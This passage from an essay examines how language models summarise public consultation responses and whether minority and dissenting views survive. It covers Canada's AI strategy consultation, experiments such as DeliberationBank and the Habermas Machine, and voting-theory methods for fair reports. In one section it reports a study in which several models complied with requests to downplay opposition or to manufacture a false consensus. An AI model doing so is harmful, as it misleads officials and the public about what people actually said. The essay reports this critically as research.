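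In their place, the conclusion reports a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa called this "a rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. The reported consensus is also hard to reconcile with the responses. By Mahajan's count, 514 of the 2,757 responses on trust (19%) are in the two clusters labelled distrust and rejection. Even if those labels are only roughly right, many of these people are unlikely to think that certification would solve the problem. The conclusion does say that it is not a "granular view" of the consultation.

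Scassa points out that people spin results without AI too. She thinks AI adds a different danger, because describing models, pipelines and success rates can make a report seem more objective than it is. But she also credits ISED with publishing the material that let others criticise it. ISED had disclosed its use of AI and released the responses and expert reports straight away, so nobody had to file an information request and wait. If it had released only the summary, Mahajan could not have done his audit, BetaKit its count or Geist his comparison. A less open government would probably have drawn less criticism for the same report.

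### From the summary to the strategy

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, mentions the consultation only in the minister's opening message, where the minister writes that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions for our country". The text does not identify any measure that changed because of a response, or explain why the government rejected particular proposals.

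Some of the measures match what respondents asked for. The government promised AI training for everyone, with public libraries as partners, and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. It also promised new privacy and online safety laws and $50 million for its AI Safety Institute. It may have planned some of these measures anyway.

The strategy also leaves out other requests. The summary report recorded creators' demands for consent and payment when AI companies use their work, but the word "copyright" does not appear in the strategy (Global News, *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*, 2026). There will be no AI-specific regulation either, according to Geist's *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026). Geist thinks dropping a broad law like the European Union's is justifiable, but finds it harder to understand why the government set no clear transparency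 requirements.

The government knew about public distrust independently of the consultation. The strategy cites survey figures in which 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. It treats low trust and low literacy as the "binding constraints" on wider use of AI, and aims to raise the share of businesses that use it from 12% to 60% by 2034. More training may help people who are unsure about AI, but it does not address the concerns of someone who understands AI well and distrusts the companies and officials in charge of it. The Denver planners Arnstein described made a similar assumption when they prescribed consumer education.

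A more faithful summary might not have changed the decision on regulation. The published report included demands for strict rules and penalties, though its conclusion left them out. According to Geist, the minister had begun the process by remarking that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. The people who asked for strict rules could at least have expected the government to explain why it disagreed.

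## Experiments on minority views in AI-written summaries

Mahajan could not separate the work of ISED's language models from that of its editors, because his audit covered only the finished report. In an experiment, researchers choose the model, write its instructions and know every opinion that went in. If a view is missing from the summary, they know no editor removed it.

### 3,000 opinions and 18 models

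For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions were open, such as how to improve tipping, and five had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, read a summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it represented their view. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers call the whole collection DeliberationBank.

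People can't rate every summary against every opinion, because 18 models each summarising 1,000 opinions on just one question would require 18,000 ratings. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Given a question, a summary and one person's opinion, it produces four scores between 0 and 1. They used it to compare 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. The researchers asked the models for "an overall summary" and did not mention minority views.

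### Feeling outnumbered and being unusual

For the test on minorities, the researchers put two of the questions to 1,000 new participants each: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Zhu and colleagues think it was larger on tariffs because fewer people saw themselves as a minority on that question, which made their views easier to overlook.

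People can be wrong about what most others think, so the researchers also identified opinions that were statistically unusual. These scored 0.03 lower on one question and 0.04 lower on the other. Across all ten original topics, the gap was 0.036. When the researchers assigned people to a "minority" at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002.

The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%, and the clinic consultation suggests why. The 290 opponents may well know they are outnumbered, but many of their letters will resemble one another. The 30 people who wrote about the Sunday bus made an unusual point, but few of them would say they disagree with most of the town. An official who searched for unusual texts would find the responses about the bus and could miss most of the people who feel outnumbered.

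Neither definition picks out the 60 people who think the council has already decided. The participants in DeliberationBank were writing for academics who had no decision to make, so they had no consulting body to distrust. Some answers about tariffs probably expressed distrust of the government, but the researchers did not score them separately. To test whether summaries omit distrust more often than other rare views, they could add 60 accusations against a council and 60 complaints about a bus company to a set of real responses, then compare how many summaries mention each.

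### How much is 0.08?

The scale makes these gaps look smaller than they are. The researchers had to fit two kinds of rating onto it, so one step on the five-point scale is worth only 0.125. A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a step, and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth. The tariff gap is roughly as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The same average gap can result from very different outcomes. A gap of 0.08 would arise if everyone in the minority found the summary slightly worse, or if 16% of them dropped from the top rating to the bottom one and the rest did not change. A council could accept a summary that was a little vague about all its critics, but not one that left out every sixth objection.

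These figures also depend on DeliberationJudge, whose scores for representativeness correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.47), though better than those of GPT-5 after seeing five examples (0.37). Some of the disagreement may come from variation in the people's ratings. Each judgement came from one person comparing a summary with their own opinion, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

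With a correlation of 0.47, the judge's scores can't reliably show whether a summary covered one person's letter, such as the daughter's about her mother's appointment. The scores are more useful for large groups because random errors mostly cancel out, as the tiny gaps between random groups confirm. Systematic errors would remain. If the judge tends to miss that a general sentence covers an unusual opinion, minorities will get lower scores even when the summary is fair. The agreement among the 18 models does not rule this out, since the same judge scored them all. The low scores of two groups with so little overlap are more reassuring, because a single flaw in the judge would have to affect both. The simplest check would be to show the summaries to the minority participants and ask whether their views were covered.

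A council also could not rely on DeliberationJudge to assess its own report, because the correlation fell to 0.20 on two questions outside the tool's training, one about phones in schools and the other about flexible working.

Some papers cite the DeliberationBank study as evidence of another bias, in which a summary depends on the order of the responses. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) is one of them, although Pei and Pentland also worked on DeliberationBank. The latest version of the study still lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but the test in its appendix finds no order effect. The study is therefore poor evidence that responses near the top of the list get more attention. An official worried about this can shuffle the responses, run the model again and compare the two summaries.

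### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an earlier system, the Habermas Machine, to write statements that a small group of people can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The system ended up giving minorities more weight than their share of the group.

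Members of a group privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the members the most popular statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to produce revised statements.

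To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers turned opinions and statements into embeddings and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated the minority's weight in each statement, from 0 (at the majority's position) to 1 (at the minority's). The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first drafts was 0.29, in proportion to its size. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36.

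Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority and so draws criticism mainly from the minority. People who agree with a draft have little to add, while those it misrepresents can say exactly what is wrong. The new information in the second round therefore comes mostly from dissenters, even though everyone has the same chance to comment. If the clinic's council sent its draft summary to all 1,000 respondents, the 60 could point out that "concerns about the process" is not what they wrote.

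The extra weight did not make the statements less popular. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, all the groups wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher. The human mediators never received criticisms, so the study didn't test whether a person would have used them just as well. Perhaps any competent writer would, in which case a council could get the same benefit without AI.

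However, a statement can move towards "disagree" without including the minority's actual reason. Outside raters found no significant difference between the AI's and human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view. The experiment also did not test what happens to a point that 3% of people make, such as the missing bus, because the smallest possible minority in a group of five is 20%.

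People's opinions also moved, more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Such agreement may be welcome in a group that has to act together, but in a consultation, a statement that everyone endorses could lead councillors to think nobody had ever objected.

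Several later critics object to the aim of finding common ground. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated the objection to seeking common ground, arguing that a group statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement.

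The developers agree that such choices matter. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers could deliberately amplify minorities by changing how the system counts the predicted votes. An earlier version compared several rules, from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. If a rule compares how strongly people feel, participants can gain influence by exaggerating.

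### Models from 2026

The models in both studies are now outdated. Najera and colleagues compared how four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 from 2026, sorted comments on food benefits. Gemini and GPT-5.4 produced on average 232 and 237 themes, while the older Llama and Mistral models produced 162 and 137. Mistral was the most accurate at identifying support and opposition. A council that chose a model for that accuracy would have picked the one that merged the most arguments, though some of the other models' extra themes may be different names for the same point.

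Najera and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing the task. GPT-5.4 produced between 196 and 288 themes per version. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

Using several models may not be enough to catch what one of them misses. In a smaller test on 40 comments, a human reader labelled each comment, then saw the labels from four models and could revise her own. Her revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had offered. Because the test had only one reader, it is hard to say whether these interpretations were insights or personal preferences.

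Language models are a poor substitute for people who never responded. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could write the kinds of comments that different groups send to US agencies. In the real comments, companies mostly wrote about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. Procedure accounted for 60% of the claims in the models' comments, compared with 16% in the real ones. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. A council that used a model to write comments on behalf of patients who hadn't responded would be unlikely to learn, for example, that a receptionist turns away people whose bus is late.

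### Whoever writes the instructions

A model may preserve objections when asked for a fair account but drop them when an official asks for something else. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested seven models on ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. Each dispute had four stakeholder groups, and the model had to help one side.

In one version, the researchers asked for a strong two-minute statement that was open about another group's main concern. In another, they asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less room for the opposition. In a third, they asked the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed. A Claude model scored how well each answer preserved dissent, from 1 to 5. The researchers showed it the request behind each answer but not their label for that version. The table shows five of the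 seven models.

| Model | Open advocacy | Brief caveats | False consensus | Refused or redirected the false-consensus request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 20% |
| Gemma 4B | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0% |

Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request for a false consensus, but its score fell by 2.2 points when the researchers asked only for brief caveats, a drop that only Claude Sonnet matched. Across all seven models, that request lowered the score by 1.67 points. The share of answers that mentioned all four groups, measured by keywords rather than by the AI judge, also fell, from 83% to 41%.

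Models can be expected to write less about the opposition when asked to. The first version also explicitly asked for another group's concern, so the comparison can't show what the models do without either instruction. The disputes were few and invented, and the models were writing speeches for one side, not summaries of a consultation. But a busy communications officer might make a similar request for brief caveats without meaning to mislead anyone, such as "focus on the main messages and keep concerns short", and a model would probably comply. Readers of the summary report would not know unless the council published its instructions. ISED did not disclose the instructions it used in Canada.

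Instructions can also help. Shah and colleagues added a short prompt telling the models to identify everyone affected, keep opposing concerns and steer manipulative requests towards honest advocacy. With this prompt, GPT-5.4's score when asked for brief caveats rose from 3.2 to 4.4, with smaller gains for Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B. In a council, however, the official who wants the concerns kept short may also decide whether to add such a prompt.

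## Methods for keeping objections in the record

An official who writes the whole summary report decides how much space objections get, whatever tools she uses. People who disagree with the consulting body have more control over this if they write part of the report themselves.

### Minority reports

Small citizens' panels have recorded dissent for decades. In the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s, about 15 lay people question experts in public and then write a report. The experts may correct factual mistakes in the report but may not change the panel's opinions. The panel looks for agreement, but members who can't accept a conclusion may record their own. Organisers of citizens' juries often require a large majority, such as 80%, for a recommendation, and let members who disagree explain why in a minority report.

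In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury of more than 300 residents under what circumstances, if any, the state could store nuclear waste from other countries. Two-thirds answered that it should not do so under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented, and did not trust the government to run the project. The other third would have accepted the plan under certain conditions, and the jury's report gave both positions and the share of jurors who held each. A minority report protects whichever side is outnumbered, which in this case was the jurors open to the plan rather than the government's critics.

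The method fits Mill's advice to hear arguments from people who believe them. It also keeps a defeated argument available for the next decision. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that democracy is valuable because it "institutionalizes losing", which lets a community revise its decisions later.

People who respond to a consultation usually don't meet each other, as jurors do. The council in the clinic example could invite the 290 opponents to choose a few authors and promise to print two pages from them unedited. The most likely volunteer is the surgeon, who has the time and the skill, and her two pages might be mostly about the flats. The 60 people who think the council has already decided might refuse the invitation, or they might accuse named officers of lying, and the council's lawyers would cut the accusation. The 30 who reported the missing Sunday bus have no opposing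 case to write, so a minority report would not help them.

### Representing discourses instead of people

In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose giving a voice to each way of seeing an issue, however few people share it. They reason that a decision improves when people criticise it from every relevant angle, and that this doesn't require giving each angle seats in proportion to its popularity. Proportional seats may even do harm, because they can lead to group polarisation. They would sometimes include a viewpoint that nobody holds, although Nemeth's experiments suggest that a devil's advocate would have less effect than a sincere critic.

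A discourse, in Dryzek's sense, includes assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. Dryzek and Niemeyer imagine a small "Chamber of Discourses" with several articulate members for each discourse. A person may hold more than one discourse. They give the example of a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another to protect his job. Many of the clinic's 620 conditional supporters may be similarly divided, and a summary that records them only as "support" leaves out part of what they think.

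Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest Q methodology, among other techniques, for finding the discourses. Researchers collect several hundred statements about an issue from discussions, letters and speeches, and choose 35 to 60 that cover the different kinds of assumption. Participants then sort these statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of people who sorted the statements in similar ways. Each shared pattern is a discourse, and the analysis also shows how closely each person matches it.

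A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses this way. One of them, "authoritarian development", combined rejection of both the Soviet past and the post-communist present with hope for prosperity under a disciplined autocracy. The two people whose views matched it most closely were a student and a construction worker. The construction worker claimed not to care about politics and would probably never have volunteered to speak at a public meeting.

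For the clinic, an analyst using Q methodology could take statements from the responses and ask a mixture of respondents and other patients to sort them. Sorting would also record each person's reaction to what others wrote, whereas a letter contains only what its writer chose to mention. Besides the officers' discourse about costs and the residents' about a familiar doctor, the analyst might find a third, about a council that consults only after deciding. Themes about the clinic's merits leave little room for that third discourse. Q methodology can include it because the analyst asks participants who has the power to act and what motives those people have, which is what the 60 wrote about.

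The point about the missing bus would probably be left out, since people in all three discourses could accept that no bus runs on Sundays. The surgeon's dislike of the flats is an interest, which Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish from a discourse. The method also gives analysts a lot of power, because they choose the statements and decide how many discourses to report. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge the risk of "empowering an unaccountable social scientific elite" and suggest using several methods. For example, if interviews reveal a discourse that a survey missed, the council can include it.

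### Guarantees for groups that are large enough

Computer scientists have taken a different approach, based on the mathematics of elections. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, explain that choosing a few opinions for a report is like electing a committee, with the opinions as candidates. Voting theorists have a minimum standard of fairness for committees, called justified representation. Suppose *n* people each approve some of the opinions, and the report has room for *k*. A group is large enough to have a claim if

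group size ≥ n ÷ k

and all its members approve at least one opinion in common. The report meets the standard if, in every such group, at least one member approves something in the report.

This standard is weaker than it sounds. If a group of 100 people is just large enough to qualify, the report need only include a sentence that one of them approves. It can ignore the other 99, and the sentence need not be about the view the group shares.

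Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the idea to statements that nobody has written yet. In their system, a language model predicts how well a statement would suit each person, based on what that person wrote, and writes new statements to suit as many people as possible. The system picks a statement, assigns it to an equal share of the participants, sets those people aside and repeats the process with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model did both tasks perfectly, the result would satisfy a stricter standard, balanced justified representation, under which each statement stands for about the same number of people, so a popular view gets more statements than a rare one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called this the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

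In a trial, the system turned the views of 100 US residents on abortion into five statements. The researchers then showed the statements to another 100 residents and matched each person to one of them, in equal groups. In this second group, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than "well" represented. But with five statements for 100 people, a view held by 19 was not guaranteed a place among them. Most Americans have also heard the main positions on abortion many times, so five statements may represent people better on that subject than they would on a local clinic.

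### Ten sentences about the clinic

If the council's summary report has ten sentences for 1,000 responses, a group needs at least 100 members to be guaranteed any representation in it. The groups of 620 and 290 qualify, but the groups of 60 and 30 don't. The table shows how long the report would have to be for each group to qualify.

| Group | Responses | Sentences needed | Share of a 100-word report |
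|---|---|---|---|
| Support with conditions | 620 | 2 | 62 words |
| Opposition | 290 | 4 | 29 words |
| "The council has already decided" | 60 | 17 | 6 words |
| No Sunday bus | 30 | 34 | 3 words |
| One person with a point of her own | 1 | 1,000 | a tenth of a word |

The last column follows a later version of the method. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, limit the report's total length instead of the number of statements, so a small group can claim a short statement. In a 100-word report, the 30 could claim "No Sunday bus" and the 60 could claim "The council has already decided". This helps small groups, but not the daughter who noticed the fault in the attendance figures. Boehmer and colleagues also allow for a model that makes mistakes, and the larger its mistakes, the larger a group must be for the guarantee to protect it.

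The stricter standard can leave small groups worse off. Under ordinary justified representation, one sentence for the supporters and one for the opponents would be enough, and an official could use the other eight for the bus, the distrust and anything else she thought important. Boehmer and colleagues consider giving both sides equal space misleading. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, and equal space makes the two opinions look equally common. Under the stricter standard, each of the clinic's ten sentences must stand for 100 people, so six go to the supporters and two to the opponents. The last two must cover the remaining 20 supporters, 90 opponents, 60 distrustful people and 30 who mentioned the bus. A program that searches for a sentence 100 of these people can accept might well produce one such as "some respondents had concerns about access and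 process".

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a different aim, that as many people as possible should approve at least one idea in the report. This rule would suit the clinic better. Once the supporters and the opponents each have a sentence, the sentence that satisfies the most new people is about distrust, and the next is about the bus. The council could print the number of people beside each sentence to avoid the false balance that worries Boehmer and colleagues. However, the rule would fail if 200 people each made a different point, because it would give the council no basis for choosing the flaw in the attendance figures over a complaint about the colour of the new building.

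Hafid and colleagues compared several such rules on six questions about protest, using votes from between 105 and 307 Americans per question. On the two most divisive questions, when the report had room for only two or three opinions, rules based on justified representation left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of. Picking the most popular opinions did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. A rule that looked for varied opinions usually covered the full range best. Each participant had voted on only a few opinions, and a model had filled in the rest, but the results were similar on a second dataset with no missing votes. Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that justified representation can leave out a new but very unpopular opinion.

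### Polis and statements that every group accepts

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government has used to consult on national policy, looks for agreement between opposing groups. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that the statements and votes therefore come from the same public. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike and gives each statement a score for "group-informed consensus", which is essentially the share of each group that agrees, multiplied together.

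Suppose the clinic's supporters and opponents form two groups. If 90% of supporters and 80% of opponents agree that the new site needs a Sunday bus, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 10% of supporters and 85% of opponents agree that the council has already decided, that statement scores only 0.085. A council that published only the highest-scoring statements would leave out this accusation, even though most opponents believe it.

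A complaint about a bus timetable does well on Polis because the platform separates the number of people who think of a point from the number who agree with it. One passenger can post the complaint, and hundreds who had never checked the timetable can vote for it. In an ordinary consultation, if 30 of 1,000 respondents mention the bus, officials can only guess what the other 970 think. Polis can also show which statements set each group apart, and a council that published those statements as well would keep more of the dissent. But Polis works on votes, so it can't process letters.

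In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that Polis protects only the groups its software finds. They also object that the Habermas Machine's voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority, and that minorities received extra weight in its trials only on average. They propose letting groups of any size veto a statement. For example, a group with 30% of the people could block a statement if all its members preferred more than 70% of the possible alternatives to it.

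In the clinic example, suppose a language model writes 100 versions of a one-line summary, including "a clear majority supported the proposal". The 60 are 6% of respondents, so they can block that line if they all prefer at least 95 of the other versions. They could do so if nearly all of those versions mentioned their accusation, but not if only half did. The strength of their veto therefore depends on what the model tends to write, which depends on who instructs it. Chooi and colleagues accept that people must broadly trust the source of the alternatives. They tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT had invented for imaginary people, so the test doesn't show how real critics would use a veto.

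### A separate list for new facts and objections

All these rules choose statements by how many people approve of them. That suits a report meant to describe public opinion, but the legal duty to consider objections depends on their content, and so does their value to a council when the objectors know something it doesn't. The council therefore needs a second list of statements, chosen for their content.

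This list would include any claim or objection that the council had not already dealt with and that, if correct, would change the plan or the reasons for it, even if only one response mentioned it. The missing bus would be listed, as would the daughter's point about patients whom the clinic turns away for being late. The list would also include the accusation that the council has already decided, because a signed building contract would make the consultation unfair. Further letters making the same point would be added to a count beside the existing entry. Next to each entry, the council would write what it had checked and what it had found.

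Somebody still has to recognise that an objection matters, and the official who filed the daughter's letter under "general opposition" would not have put it on the list. A language model could suggest entries, and the council could require a written reason for rejecting any of them. The list might also become long. If 1,000 responses produced 150 separate points, few councillors would read them all, and someone would have to summarise them.

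### Auditing a draft and rewriting it

Mahajan has built an open-source tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that lets officials run his kind of audit before they publish. An official uploads the responses and a draft summary. The software groups similar responses, shows how well the draft covers each group, and lists the ideas the draft leaves out. The official then revises the draft and runs the audit again to see whether it covers the neglected groups better. Mahajan suggests that governments publish these measurements with every consultation report.

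This could help people whom officials overlook because of how they write, which was Young's concern. If the 60 used dozens of phrases for the same suspicion, the software might still group them, and the official would see that the group had low coverage and could read its letters. Coverage by group is more useful than scores for individuals, which vary with the choice of software, as the Canadian audit showed.

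Officials whose summaries are scored may write them to improve the score. The sentence "Some respondents believed that the council had already decided" would bring the report closer to the 60 letters. "Almost nobody believed that the council had already decided" might do so nearly as well, because measures of similarity detect negation poorly. Mahajan's own results show that a good score doesn't guarantee a good summary. One of his measures was the distance between the responses and the summary, where lower is better. On education, the official summary scored 0.706, and a set of quotations that a program had chosen to minimise the distance scored 0.594. The best score, 0.488, went to the mathematical averages of the groups, which are lists of numbers rather than readable text.

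A council could reduce this risk by using the scores only to decide which letters to read again, and by having someone other than the report's author judge the result. It should also set the cut-off for low coverage at the first draft and keep it there, because Mahajan's cut-off rises with the average, which would hide a general improvement. Mahajan reports no trial of the Lab with officials, so it is unknown whether summaries revised this way seem fairer to the people they describe.

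### Links, published responses and checks by participants

Traceability lets outsiders do some of this checking. Each claim in the report links to the responses behind it, and each respondent gets a reference number she can use to find where the council used her response. The Provenance Lab, for example, has a view that connects claims to the nearest responses and a page where participants can check whether the summary represented them.

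Tracing claims back to responses and tracing responses forward to claims catch different faults. A reader who traced the claim "some respondents had concerns about the process" to its sources would find 60 people accusing the council of having made up its mind, and would see how much the official had softened their accusation. But links from claims to responses can't reveal an objection that never became a claim. Mahajan points out that a summary can have a source for every sentence and still leave out most of a dissenting group. The daughter would discover the omission only by starting from her own letter and finding no claim linked to it.

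Publishing the responses lets journalists and researchers look for omissions, as they did in Canada, but it also exposes the people who wrote them. The nurse who criticised her employer's plan may be recognisable from the details of her shift even if the council removes her name, and she may not write at all if she knows her manager can read her letter. She could choose to have only a short, anonymous version published, though readers would then have to trust the official who shortened it.

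The council can also send its draft to respondents and ask what it got wrong. The Habermas Machine's second round suggests that people whom a draft misrepresents have the most to add. Even a low response rate may be enough to recover a point that several people share. If each person has a 10% chance of replying, there is about a 4% chance that none of the 30 writes back about the bus. The check works less well for a single respondent such as the daughter, who has a 90% chance of not replying, and for people who expect nothing from it. If the 60 are only one-fifth as likely to reply as the others, there is about a 30% chance that none of them does.

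Beth Simone Noveck, an American scholar of digital government, combines several of these ideas in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy in August 2026. She thinks AI has made processing public comments so cheap that governments can now afford to listen but often don't know how, and she proposes five standards for AI-assisted listening. The result should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and let readers trace it to the evidence. The people it represents should be able to contest it, and it should be clearly connected to decisions that matter. Published responses, links and draft checks can help with the first four standards, but the fifth depends on what the government does after the report is finished.

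### An experiment in which everybody lost

Supporters of a better record often hope that people will more readily accept a decision they dislike if they can see how others reached their views. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 American crowd-workers. They voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, the screen showed a decision that went against them.

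The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to first speak with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. They also randomly assigned about half of all participants to see a chart of other people before learning the decision. Each figure on the chart represented someone who had been interviewed, and its position showed how much a language model predicted that person would support the proposal. Participants could click on a figure to read about that person's experiences and hear them in the person's own voice.

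Fulay and colleagues found that, among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt that they understood it better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to comply (0.34) and felt more heard (0.29), but these two results were less certain. The interview alone made people feel more heard (0.51) but had no clear effect on their trust. Persuasion probably does not explain these effects, since seeing other people's reasons did not measurably change participants' own positions on the proposals.

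The chart raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had also given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and were more disappointed to lose. If so, a council that asks residents for long personal accounts and then decides against them may gain less trust by showing its evidence than a council that asked for less.

In follow-up conversations with 22 participants, some doubted that anybody would look at their profile. One wanted a guarantee that a minimum number of voters would see each profile. The researchers considered displaying the number of views, but feared that people would exaggerate to attract attention, as they do on social media. Another participant rejected the explanation that a proposal had passed because most people supported it, saying, "That's not a reason." Gutmann and Thompson take the same view.

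In the experiment, the researchers had fixed every decision in advance and selected the profiles on each chart so that the average matched the result. One participant who never saw a chart suspected that the process was "rigged", and another wondered whether the percentages were real. In a sense they were right, yet the participants who saw the chart trusted the fixed result more. The researchers had good reason to fix the decisions, because they wanted to study people who lose. But their finding means that a council could use the same display to win trust it had not earned, which would fail O'Neill's standard of well-placed trust.

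### Arnstein's objection to a better record

Arnstein would ask what an accurate record obliges the council to do. The council could print the opponents' two pages, list the missing bus, link every sentence to its sources, and still close the clinic on the date it had planned. In South Australia, the government received a clear record of a two-thirds refusal, and the premier responded by proposing a referendum. The plan collapsed because the premier had made cross-party support a condition of going further and the opposition party came out against it.

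The residents of Philadelphia had a stronger position for a while because they could hold up any plan they had not agreed to. The clinic's council could offer a weaker form of this power by promising not to vote until every objection on its list has a written answer. But the council would still write the answers itself, and unless a court or higher authority enforced the promise, it could drop the promise as soon as an objection became inconvenient.
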